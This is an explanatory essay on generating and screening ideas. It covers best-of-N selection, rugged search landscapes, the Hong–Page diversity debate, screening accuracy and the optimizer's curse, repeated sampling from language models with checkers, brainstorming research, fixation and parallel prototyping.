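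If no choice affects the value of another (*K* is zero), a designer can settle each one separately, and any series of improvements leads to the single highest peak. If every choice depends on all the others, changing one gives the whole design a new, unrelated value. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 designs, and each design has ten neighbours that differ from it in one choice. A design has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all ten neighbours, so about 93 of the designs are local peaks. A designer who makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stop at the first local peak they reach.

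In an invented example, a petrol car scores 60. A designer can give it an electric motor, a large battery or a chassis that holds the battery under the floor. Each change on its own makes the car worse. A large battery just adds weight, for example, and an electric motor has almost nothing to run on without one. With all three changes, the car scores 95. A team that tests the petrol car and its three closest variants will conclude that the petrol car is best. But a team that happens to start from a clumsy conversion with a motor and a battery, which scores only 55, needs only the new chassis to reach 95.

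The clumsy conversion would lose any contest with the petrol car, but it is still the more useful starting point. The best-of-*N* formula accounts for this potential only if quality means what an idea could become after further work, which is how Girotra and colleagues define it. Screeners who judge ideas as they stand will tend to reject such starting points.

*Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2011) reports that research with the NK model favours parallel search when *K* is high. It adds that hardly anyone has measured how rugged real landscapes are, though a study of patents is one exception. Instead of searching in parallel, people can build on each other's work in turn. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compares the two approaches in simulations and experiments. The better approach depended on the complexity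 of the problem and on one aspect of the solvers' skill, how much freedom they had in changing a solution.

### Are unusual ideas better?

If people who work separately keep having the same ideas, a large pool will contain far fewer distinct ideas than its size suggests. Kornish and Ulrich looked for such repetition in five pools totaling 1,368 ideas. The contributors were business and engineering students, many of them mid-career professionals, who worked independently and typically submitted five ideas each. The topics were new ventures, web-based products, classroom technology and, in two of the pools, products for college students. Another 230 people read lists of about 80 ideas and grouped those that were similar and those that were essentially identical.

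Exact repetition was rare. Kornish and Ulrich counted two ideas as identical when at least 70 percent of the people who saw both said they were. By that measure, between 93 and 96 percent of the ideas were distinct in four of the pools, and 87 percent were distinct in classroom technology, the narrowest topic. With a looser threshold of 50 percent, the figures fell to between 69 and 87 percent.

They used the repeats to estimate how many ideas remained, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If a biologist catches fish one at a time, throws them back and rarely sees the same one twice, the lake must hold many. If there are *T* distinct ideas and each is equally likely to come up, *n* attempts should produce

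*u* = *T*(1 − e^(−*n*/*T*))

distinct ones. For new ventures, 232 attempts gave 220 distinct ideas, so *T* is about 2,165, with a 95 percent interval from 1,205 to 3,704. For classroom technology it is about 1,100. These totals describe what similar people would come up with if they carried on indefinitely. A different group of contributors would have a different total.

When Kornish and Ulrich sorted the ideas into broader categories, such as travel products or ways to carry small items, each pool contained between 84 and 90 percent of the categories they estimated to exist. The ideas were also more tightly clustered than they would be by chance. A few hundred ideas had therefore covered most of the categories these people were going to reach, and further ideas from them would mostly have been variants within those categories. If quality depends mainly on the category, the quality of those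 variants is highly correlated, so they add little to the chance of finding an excellent idea.

Kornish and Ulrich then asked whether unusual ideas, those similar to few others, were more valuable. Ten to twenty fellow students had rated each idea on a ten-point scale. In ten statistical tests, two for each pool, unusual ideas were never significantly better. In five of the tests, ideas from larger clusters were better, though one of these results was weak. The effect was small even in the strongest case, where each additional idea in a cluster was associated with a rating 0.06 points higher. A plausible reason is that people propose more solutions to problems that more people have.

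This is fair evidence against picking an idea because it is odd, but little evidence against a varied set, because the tests measure the average value of unusual ideas, while the case for variety depends on the best idea in the set. Unusual ideas could be slightly worse on average and still include the winner more often than their number would suggest, as source B does. Peer ratings may also favour familiar ideas, and Kornish and Ulrich acknowledge that the ratings might predict commercial success poorly.

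*Geometrics of the Adjacent Possible* (2023) maps inventions by how they relate to established fields and finds that US patents were more likely to yield monetary value near the fringes of those fields. Most of Edison's inventions were near these fringes, while most of Tesla's were in less established areas. This suggests that ideas moderately far from what exists are more likely to be valuable than ideas as far away as possible, at least among patented inventions.

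### Does diversity beat ability?

A bolder argument is that variety among the searchers helps too. Hong and Page (2004) made this case in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They reported that a team of randomly picked solvers can beat a team of the best individual ones. Page later summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", and people have cited it in debates on hiring, university admissions and democracy.

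In their model, team members take turns improving a solution. Each works until she is stuck, the next continues from there, and the team stops when nobody can find an improvement. Page stresses in *Making the Difference* that the gains come from combining people's tools, not from holding a portfolio. This argument differs from the best-of-*N* formula, in which ideas never combine.

The theorem concerns a finite set of solutions with a single best one, and solvers who never make a solution worse. A second copy of a solver adds nothing, because it gets stuck exactly where the first copy did. There are three further conditions:

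- Every solver, working alone, fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average result than any other.

Hong and Page conclude that if solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, then for some team sizes a random team outperforms an equally large team of the best solvers from a larger random draw.

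*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) uses a pool of six solvers and a die to show how little the theorem establishes. If 50 rolls of the die choose a random team, it will almost certainly include all six solvers and, by the second condition, always find the best solution. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and only the best 50 solvers are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. The random team wins because it has the other five solvers as well as the best one. An employer can't hire 50 copies of one person, so the theorem has no bearing on choosing among real applicants. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as originally stated and needs the extra assumption that no two solutions are equally good.

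Hong and Page also ran a simulation, to which their theorem doesn't apply. In it, 2,000 points are arranged in a circle, each with a random value. A solver is a list of three step sizes between 1 and 20, and moves forward by one of its steps whenever that leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 possible solvers, and a team of ten chosen at random did better than a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness. When she built teams that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the typical random team.

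Thompson's objection is weaker here because the diversity measure is flawed. It compares two solvers position by position, so a solver with steps 1, 2, 3 and another with steps 3, 1, 2 count as completely different even though they have the same steps. A team stops only where none of its steps leads higher, so what matters is how many different steps it has. In the two teams that Thompson prints, the ten best solvers have 10 different steps between them, and the ten random solvers have 19 of the possible 20. A team with the top score on the flawed measure can have as few as 10. The simulation therefore illustrates a benefit of variety, if variety means the range of steps available to the team.

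This benefit is still artificial, because the values are random. There is no structure for an expert to understand, and a solver that checked every point would beat any team. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed the models and concluded that they give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) disputes Page's reply to Thompson. It also changes the assumptions to allow what it considers a fair comparison, and derives a theorem that ability beats diversity.

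The theorem also can't apply to a choice between two options, as *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) points out. The second condition requires that some solver can move from the worse option to the better one. That solver always ends at the better option, which violates the first condition.

The mechanism behind the simulation is more believable than the slogan. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that people who search in different ways are less likely to get stuck in the same place, while the best individual searchers tend to resemble one another. It predicts that random groups will be more varied than expert groups when the landscape is rugged enough and there are many ways to search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research which found that diversity mattered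 more than individual ability when groups estimated quantities, but ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

All the Hong and Page models also assume that everyone recognises an improvement on sight. But the students who invented products could hardly tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and building on each other's suggestions did not help them.

### When spread does harm

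The best-of-*N* formula ignores the bad ideas because it assumes they can be discarded without harm. By symmetry, the expected quality of the worst of *N* ideas is μ − σ · *m*(*N*). With 100 ideas, that is about 25 for source A and 7 for source B. A publisher can throw away a bad outline, but ecologists who release an insect to control a weed can't undo the release if it starts eating crops, and doctors may learn that a treatment is dangerous only by harming a patient.

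Suppose any idea worth less than 10 does damage when tried, and nobody can spot such ideas beforehand. Source A produces one about three times in 100,000, and source B about once in 100. Over 100 trials, the chance of at least one harmful idea is 0.3 percent with A and 63 percent with B. On average, B's best idea is worth 7.5 points more than A's. If each harmful idea does more than about 8 points of damage, the firm should choose source A, even with 100 ideas to pick from.

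## Can later screening make up for ideas that were never generated?

The best-of-*N* formula assumes that a firm recognises its best idea, but real screeners often don't. Better screening can therefore improve the result without new ideas. But if nobody can add to the pool later, the result can be no better than the best idea already in it.

Deng and colleagues call idea generation a bottleneck partly for this reason. But the limit matters most to a firm that already selects ideas nearly as good as the best it has generated. If screeners regularly overlook the best idea in the set, adding an even better one may change little, because they will probably overlook that one too.

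### What accurate screening is worth

*Screening accuracy*, *r*, is the correlation between an idea's score at screening and its true quality. Screeners with an accuracy of 1 rank every idea correctly, and screeners with an accuracy of 0 might as well draw lots. Assume that quality and scores are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and an idea that scores one standard deviation above the average is, on average, *r* standard deviations better than the average idea. The highest of *N* scores lies on average *m*(*N*) standard deviations above the mean score, so the idea with that score has an expected quality of

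E[chosen] = μ + *r* · σ · *m*(*N*).

The table applies this to ideas whose quality has a standard deviation of 10.

| Number of ideas | Screening accuracy | Expected gain over the average idea |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 16.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 25.1 |

Generating 900 more ideas improves quality almost exactly as much as raising screening accuracy from 0.5 to 0.65. The bottleneck is the stage where another point of quality costs least, so identifying it requires knowing prices as well as the formula.

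If a second judge is as good as the first and makes independent errors, averaging their scores raises accuracy to 0.63 and the gain from 12.5 to 15.9. Suppose an idea costs $50 to produce and $5 to read. A second reading of 100 ideas costs $500, while producing and reading 900 more costs $49,500. Even if a language model supplied the extra ideas for a cent each, reading them would cost $4,500, nine times as much as the second judge.

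A firm limited to 1,000 readings could have one judge read each of 1,000 ideas, for a gain of 16.2. If ten judges each read the same 100 ideas instead, accuracy rises to 0.88 and the gain to 22.0. With twenty judges and 50 ideas, the gain falls to 21.0. Once screening is good, adding ideas helps more than improving screening further. At an accuracy of 0.95, perfect screening would increase the gain by only about 5 percent, while ten times as many ideas would increase it by 29 percent.

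A larger set of ideas can also make screening worse. Van den Ende and Kijkuit (Rotterdam School of Management, 2014) doubt that reviewers will take idea number 532 seriously, and expect them to choose it only if they see at once that it is useful. If reading 1,000 ideas instead of 100 lowers screening accuracy from 0.5 to 0.39, the firm gains nothing from the extra 900 ideas.

Poor screening can also weaken the case for variable ideas. With perfect screening, source B, whose ideas are worse on average but vary more, overtakes source A once the firm collects four ideas. If screening accuracy is 0.5 for both sources, B overtakes A only at 28 ideas. But accuracy may well differ between them. If judges make errors of the same size with both, they will rank B's ideas more accurately, because the real differences between those ideas are larger. Accuracy for B is then 0.65, and B overtakes A at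 five ideas.

### How well people choose among ideas

An accuracy of 0.5 may be too high for people judging their own ideas. In the experiment by Girotra and colleagues, each group ranked its five favourite ideas, and the correlation between these rankings and the independent ratings was below 0.2 even in the better arrangement. The rankings students made alone, before meeting their group, predicted the ratings better than the group rankings did.

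At an accuracy of 0.2, choosing from 100 ideas gives a gain of 5.0 instead of 25.1. Raising accuracy to 0.4 would double that gain. The firm would need about two million ideas to get the same doubling without better accuracy. The true accuracy may be higher than 0.2, since the groups ranked only their favourites, and it is harder to rank ideas that are close in quality.

In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) tested whether people who have more ideas choose better ones. Groups of three psychology students suggested improvements to their department's teaching and then chose the four they thought best. Some groups worked together, and in others each member generated and chose ideas alone in a separate room. A trained rater scored the originality and feasibility of every idea from 1 to 5.

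*From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005), the doctoral thesis that describes the experiment in full, reports results for 42 groups. Three people working alone produced 57 ideas between them, 13 of them above average in both originality and feasibility. Three people working together produced 27, with only 4 above average in both. Yet the ideas chosen under the two arrangements were equally good, and not significantly better than ideas picked at random. The correlation between the number of good ideas a group had and the originality of the ideas it chose was 0.02.

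A larger pool may still be useful. Students who worked alone chose only from their own ideas, so nobody chose from all 57. Rietzschel describes an earlier experiment by Putman and Paulus in which people who had generated ideas alone met to choose from the combined list. They picked more original ideas than groups that had worked together throughout. A similar experiment by Faure found no such difference.

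The students may also have wanted something other than what the rater was scoring. In video recordings, many groups mostly discussed their own complaints about courses and teachers. Rietzschel therefore gave 85 other students a list of 50 ideas with an average originality of 2.18. Students told to pick the four "best" ideas chose ones that averaged 1.96, lower than expected from random choice, while those told to pick the four "most creative" chose ones that averaged 2.78.

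The students' ratings of originality agreed closely with those of the trained raters, so the students could recognise original ideas. But when asked for the best ideas, they looked for feasible ones that they wanted to see happen. A firm that asks its staff to pick the "best" ideas may therefore lose the unusual ones, even if its staff are good judges of originality.

Stating the criteria does not always solve the problem. In another of Rietzschel's experiments, 55 students each generated ideas alone and then chose one. Some were told that a good idea is both original and feasible, but even their choices were not significantly better than their average idea. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

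University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this* describes two experiments in which people who chose intuitively picked ideas that were more creative and original than the pool's average, while people who deliberated did not. The intuitive choices were no more useful, however. Presentation can also mislead judges. Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that wordier descriptions make ideas seem more creative, so people can raise an idea's score without improving the idea.

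### How reviewers treat novel proposals

Adding judges removes only the errors that differ from one judge to the next. If they all undervalue the same kind of idea, their average score will undervalue it too. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues looked for shared errors like this in a real grant competition at a US medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). Researchers submitted 150 proposals on endocrine disease, and 142 accomplished scientists each scored 15 of them, chosen at random, for likely impact on a scale from 1 to 10. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities.

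The evaluators disagreed so much that differences between proposals accounted for only 26 percent of the variation in scores. A single score therefore had a correlation of about 0.5 with the proposal's average score. Its correlation with the proposal's true impact, which nobody could observe, may have been lower.

To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian assign standard medical keywords to each proposal, then calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical research. For proposals from inside the university, they could also control for the applicant's record and features of the text. Across the 689 pairings of these proposals with evaluators, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. The lower scores were mainly in the most novel fifth. Among the less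 novel proposals, slightly more novel ones tended to score higher.

Boudreau and colleagues think that evaluators misjudged ideas that fell outside what they knew, but they could not rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average. Even if they are, ranking proposals by expected quality can be a mistake for a funder who wants breakthroughs. Suppose familiar proposals average 60 in quality with a standard deviation of 5, and novel ones average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. An evaluator who ranks proposals by expected quality will put all the novel ones last, even though about 16 percent of them are worth more than 70, compared with 2 percent of the familiar ones.

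The choice of evaluators also mattered. Those with expertise closest to a proposal's topic scored it about one point lower than those with expertise furthest from it. When Boudreau and colleagues simulated a ranking by the closest experts alone, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average. Such differences can have lasting effects, because scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject, according to research the paper cites.

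### The optimizer's curse

Imperfect screening also leads people to expect too much of the idea they choose, an effect called the *optimizer's curse*. An idea usually gets the highest score partly because it is good and partly because the screeners happened to overrate it. The winner's score is therefore higher than its true value on average, even if no judge is biased.

Suppose each idea from source A (mean 50, standard deviation 10) gets a score equal to its quality plus a random error that averages zero. At an accuracy of 0.5, the best-scoring of 100 ideas has an expected score of about 100 and an expected quality of 62.5. For the best-scoring of ten ideas, the figures are 81 and 58. The larger set yields a better idea on average, but that idea falls short of its score by 38 points instead of 23. A manager who compares results with scores might wrongly conclude that generating more ideas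 did harm.

In a correction to their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) show how the problem shrinks when the options differ in true value. They simulated choices among three options whose estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
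| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 when the gap was 1. The corrected figures show that people can usually choose the right option and still substantially overestimate it.

The firm can correct for this by moving each score towards the mean before using it. In the example with source A, an idea's expected quality lies *r*², or a quarter, of the way from the mean to its score, so a score of 100 becomes an estimate of 62.5. If all scores are equally reliable, this doesn't change their order, so the firm still chooses the same idea. But the adjusted estimate helps the firm decide whether that idea is worth developing.

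If some scores are more reliable than others, the adjustment can change which idea the firm should choose. A rough sketch that scores 90 with an accuracy of 0.5 has an expected quality of 60. A tested prototype that scores 75 with an accuracy of 0.8 has an expected quality of 66, so it is the better choice if the firm can develop only one.

The curse also affects firms that test ideas on real users. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that when firms use randomised online experiments to decide which changes to launch, they often overestimate the effects of the changes they launch.

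### Can development rescue a weak idea?

Screening matters less if an innovator with the right resources can create value from just about anything. Kornish and Ulrich call this the "Midas hypothesis" in their working paper and contrast it with the proverb that you can't make a silk purse out of a sow's ear. They tested it in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (2014) with data from Quirky, a company whose online community proposed and helped to develop household products.

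*Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (Bettencourt, 2017) summarises a study by Kornish and Ulrich of 160 products from the Quirky store. Quirky's community submitted more than 100 ideas a week, and the company developed the best ones. Kornish and Ulrich showed the original ideas to people who did not know the products. Consumers rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and experts estimated how many units it would sell. Ideas that consumers rated one standard deviation higher went on to earn 51 percent more in sales. The relationship was stronger for products that had been on the market longer.

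These early ratings predicted sales, so development evidently didn't erase the differences between the original ideas. But Quirky had already rejected most submissions, so the study doesn't show what its developers could have done with the weakest. Developers may also have put more effort into the better ideas, in which case part of the 51 percent is due to development itself.

The experts' ratings predicted sales less well than the consumers' ratings did, and they were poor predictors of the number of units sold. A household goods firm may therefore be able to improve its screening fairly cheaply by asking potential customers instead of its own specialists.

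### When screening leads to new ideas

A firm that dislikes all its ideas can ask for new ones, so it isn't limited to its first pool. But asking the same people the same question again amounts to collecting a larger set of ideas in batches. It won't produce an idea that none of them would ever think of.

Going back to generate more ideas helps more if the screeners explain what was wrong with the first set. Suppose they reject ten lunchbox designs because all are hard to clean. The designers can then start from ease of cleaning, which may lead them to shapes and materials they hadn't considered.

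Developers can also combine parts of different ideas. Suppose a firm has four designs for a bicycle light, each with a different battery, mount and switch. Combining the parts gives 4³, or 64, possible designs, 60 of which nobody proposed. If all four designs use the same battery, only 16 combinations are possible, and any problem with that battery remains in all of them. Recombination therefore makes variety among the original ideas more valuable. A firm that wants to recombine ideas should keep the good parts of the designs it rejects.

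Van den Ende and Kijkuit followed ideas at Unilever's food laboratories for 14 months and found that employees usually discussed an idea with colleagues and changed it before submitting it. Discussions with people from other departments made the company more likely to adopt the idea, while discussions within the department did not. Friends and trusted colleagues also seemed to help, probably because they gave more critical feedback that led to larger changes.

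Success meant adoption, which is itself a screening decision. The discussions may have improved the ideas or taught employees how to present them. Either way, the reviewers received different candidates from the ones employees had first thought of.

### When checking is cheap

The benefit of extra candidates depends heavily on how quickly and reliably a firm or laboratory can check them. A medical researcher may need years to find out whether a treatment works, and Boudreau and colleagues note that the true quality of a research proposal is hard to establish even after the research is done. In such fields, generating more candidates mostly means making more judgements of uncertain value.

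Mathematics is close to the opposite extreme. Proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. False proofs almost never pass, so screening accuracy for correctness is close to 1. A mathematician can let an AI system try thousands of approaches and read only a proof that the checker accepts. The main difficulty is producing a correct proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and decide whether it was worth proving.

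Language models make it easy to produce many attempts at a problem through *repeated sampling*, in which a user asks a model the same question many times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers differ. If each independent attempt has a 2 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A user with a perfect checker will therefore find a correct answer 87 percent of the time, while a user who picks an answer at random will be right only 2 percent of the time.

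Choosing the most common answer can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2 percent of attempts and makes one particular mistake in 10 percent. In 100 attempts, it would produce on average about two correct answers and ten copies of the mistake. As the number of attempts grows, the model is more likely to produce a correct answer at least once, but the mistake is also more likely to be the most common answer.

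Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in an early study, *Large Language Monkeys*. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the models they tested produced at least one correct answer to more than 95 percent of a set of mathematics problems. But when they selected answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score them, the results stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

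Many automatic checks are good but imperfect. A set of software tests, for example, may accept a program that fails in situations the tests don't cover. Suppose a check accepts every right answer, which makes up a share *p* of attempts, and also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *f*).

If *p* is 2 percent and *f* is 5 percent, only 29 percent of accepted answers are right. Reducing *f* to 0.1 percent raises this to 95 percent. Further sampling makes the check more likely to accept something, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Harder problems need stricter checks because right answers are rarer. If *p* is 0.1 percent, only half of the answers that the stricter check accepts are right.

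The calculation also assumes that the model has some chance of producing the right answer. If every attempt relies on the same unsuitable method, *p* is zero, and a perfect checker will reject all the attempts, however many there are.

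## What limits the variety of ideas that people produce?

People can also keep returning to the same unsuitable method. Brainstorming is the best-known attempt to get people to produce more ideas, and wilder ones. In *Applied Imagination* (1953), Osborn gave groups four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve others' ideas, and don't criticise. The rules were meant to stop people from holding back ideas for fear of judgement. Osborn claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

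### Why groups produce fewer ideas

Researchers usually test this claim by comparing a real group with a *nominal group*, the same number of people working alone. They pool the nominal group's ideas and count repeated ideas once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. In the first experiment, from 1958, nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas as real groups of four, roughly the reverse of what Osborn had claimed.

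There were three main explanations. Group members might leave the work to others, fear criticism despite the rules, or lose ideas while waiting for others to finish speaking, which psychologists call *production blocking*. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out which mattered most.

In one experiment, 48 high-school students suggested ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the researchers to assess each person's output, which should discourage them from leaving the work to others. These students produced more ideas than the rest, but four of them working alone still produced 84 in total, compared with 32 for four working together. Fear of judgement did not explain the gap either. Students working alone had fewer ideas when they expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them, but the gap did not shrink significantly when students working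 alone and students working together both had this fear.

To test blocking, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms and used lights to show when someone else was speaking. Sixty psychology students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment.

| Arrangement | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing the others | 38 |
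| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Working alone as usual | 106 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by more than half even when people could not hear anyone else, so distraction by other people's suggestions can't be the main cause. The groups didn't run out of time either, since those in one room talked for only 73 percent of the session. There were only three groups of four in each arrangement, but the difference was very large. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so waiting to speak keeps them from developing new ones. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel also name this waiting, known as blocking, as the major cause in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a review of three decades of research.

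These experiments counted how many distinct ideas people had but didn't measure how much the ideas differed. Two versions of the same tax cut could count as two ideas. In the experiment with high-school students, ideas from real and nominal groups were about equally original on average. Having people work alone therefore gives a firm more ideas to choose from, but not necessarily a wider range. The range also depends on what each person knows and how easily they move from one idea to another.

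### Starting from different places

People who know different things start their search for a solution in different places, and a problem that is hard from one starting point may be easy from another. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) describes a chemical engineering problem that had long held up a firm. An outside physicist solved it using principles of electromagnetism.

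They studied 166 problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone can compete for a prize by solving a company's research problem. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, sometimes after years of work. On average, about 240 people read the details of each problem and ten submitted a solution. The firms judged 49 of the problems (about 30 percent) solved. Solved problems had attracted more than twice as many submissions as unsolved ones, though easier problems may attract more people.

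Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete responses. They asked how far each problem lay from the person's own field, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). The odds of winning were 3.3 percent higher with each step away from the person's field. This effect is small, and the evidence for it is weak because it was no longer statistically significant when they left out people who had worked in teams.

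However, the winners were not generalists, since people who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, slightly more likely to win. Nearly three quarters of winners based their solutions at least partly on earlier work, their own or other people's. This fits the idea that specialists can succeed in another field by bringing a method from their own, although people who didn't win relied on earlier work about as often.

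The study also reports that women were more likely to win, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's position outside the scientific establishment. Among people who submitted solutions, 9 of 113 women (8.0 percent) and 50 of 880 men (5.7 percent) won. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the result is weak evidence about whether outsiders think differently.

Outsiders may also have had an unusual advantage on InnoCentive. Firms posted problems that their own experts could not solve, so the field's standard methods had probably failed already. Those methods might well work on a new problem, so a firm should usually ask its specialists first.

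### How early ideas narrow later ones

Someone with unusual knowledge can still come up with ten versions of the same idea. One reason is *fixation*, the pull of early ideas or examples on later ones. Deng and colleagues describe two causes: thinking of some things makes related things harder to recall, and people reuse ideas they have seen without realising it. Experts are especially prone to fixation, according to the research they review, so the knowledge that gives an expert an unusual starting point can also make it hard to move beyond that point.

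In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked student designers to work alone on problems such as a spill-proof coffee cup and a measuring cup for blind people. Some students also saw pictures of existing solutions with deliberate flaws. These students tended to repeat features of those designs, including the flaws, even when told to avoid particular features.

Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, found a similar effect when people sketched new things such as toys and alien creatures. People who had first seen three examples were more likely to include features of those examples than people who had seen none. Marsh et al. (1996), in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*, found the same copying in three more experiments. Copying can be sensible, because a feature that appears in every example may well be useful. The coffee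 cup experiment is better evidence of harm because nobody had a good reason to copy the flaws. But when Purcell and Gero repeated that experiment, mechanical engineers copied the examples and industrial designers did not.

People can also become fixed on their own habits. Brucks and Huang (2020), in *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, tested whether daily practice makes people more creative. Kiger (2020), in *Practice Does Not Necessarily Make Perfect When It Comes to Creativity*, reports that 413 people practised for a few minutes a day for 12 days in a row. Some thought up names for new products. Others solved puzzles by finding a word that links three others, such as "cold" for "shoulder", "sweat" and "sore".

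The puzzle solvers improved markedly, but the number of unique names that people invented, which averaged 5.71 per session, hardly rose over the 12 days. Judges also rated the names as less novel on the last day than on the first. For a podcast app, "Podcast Organizer" might be a unique name, but "Earworm" is more novel.

A further study suggested that the number of names changed so little because practice had two opposing effects on how many ideas people produced. It made them quicker at following familiar lines of thought but less likely to try others. Participants didn't notice the problem and found the task easier as they went on. Boredom may explain some of the drop in novelty, but the puzzle solvers improved over the same number of days. The result applies to repeating one short exercise and doesn't mean that inventors become less creative over a career.

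### Writing alone and carrying on

The simplest remedy for blocking is to have people write down their ideas alone before they meet, as the hybrid groups did in Girotra and colleagues' experiment. Groups can also type ideas into a shared system at the same time. *Idea Generation, Creativity, and Incentives* (Toubia, 2006) notes that such systems reduce blocking, and that their anonymity reduces the fear of evaluation.

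Stroebe and Diehl found that even the most successful remedies for blocking only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. These remedies also do little about fixation, because someone working alone can still return to the same idea, and someone reading a shared list sees examples to copy.

Another remedy is to keep going after the first ideas run out. In the experiment with high-school students, groups had expressed more than 90 percent of their ideas within the first 10 to 12 minutes of a 15-minute session, and people working alone slowed down even sooner. First ideas often come straight from memory. In experiments where people listed uses for everyday objects such as a bottle, they tended to rely less on memory later in a session, and the uses they did not recall from memory were generally more novel. This difference was smaller when people had 30 minutes instead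 of ten.

A firm that stops after ten minutes may therefore miss few ideas overall but a larger share of the unusual ones. Asking people to continue is easy, though they may just produce variations on the ideas they already have. A new constraint can help. Brucks told Kiger that, in earlier research, requirements such as including a number in a product name had helped people keep finding novel ideas.

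### Making several prototypes before getting feedback

Feedback can also cause fixation if it arrives after the first attempt, because the designer may start improving that attempt instead of trying something else. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010), Dow, Glassco and colleagues tested whether delaying feedback helps. They asked each of 33 people, none of them professional designers, to make five prototypes and then a final version of a web ad for a design magazine.

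The 17 people in the serial group received a critique after every prototype. The 16 in the parallel group made three prototypes before receiving critiques of all three, then made two more and received critiques of those. Both groups had the same amount of time and feedback. Each critique consisted of three statements that the experimenter chose from a list of about 50 on graphic design.

Dow and colleagues ran the final ads on the social network MySpace for 15 days. Four of the magazine's editors and three advertising professionals also rated the ads, and online workers judged how similar each person's six ads were to one another.

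| | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million views | 445 | 398 |
| Expert rating (out of 50) | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity of a person's ads (7 = very similar) | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Gain in confidence (points on a 20-point scale) | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The parallel group did better on every measure, but the evidence on clicks is weaker than it looks. In a simple comparison, the difference in total clicks could easily be due to chance. In the first five days, when both groups' ads appeared about equally often, the parallel ads received 44 clicks and the serial ads 26. That difference was statistically significant, but the test treats every view as independent. All the views came from just 33 ads, so one or two unusually attractive ads could have produced much of the difference.

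The experiment offers some evidence that delaying feedback makes designs more varied, but weaker evidence that this variety makes them better. People who made more varied ads did not get more clicks or higher ratings. The parallel group may have done better because its members could compare several critiques at once and learn more about design. They also took criticism better. Eight of the 17 people in the serial group described the feedback as negative, compared with nobody in the parallel group.

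*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, a later experiment with engineering tasks, also found that making prototypes in parallel led to more successful designs and wider exploration. Participants were largely unaware of these benefits. People may therefore need a rule to make several prototypes first, since they are unlikely to discover the value of doing so from experience.

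### When it pays to stay with one idea

People can also find original ideas by exploring one line of thought in depth. In the advertising experiment, the 14 participants with some design experience made ads that were more alike than the novices' ads. Experts still rated the experienced group's ads higher, by 25.7 points to 21.0, a larger gap than the one between the parallel and serial groups. Dow and colleagues suggest that experienced designers may already know which areas are promising, while novices have to find out by trying.

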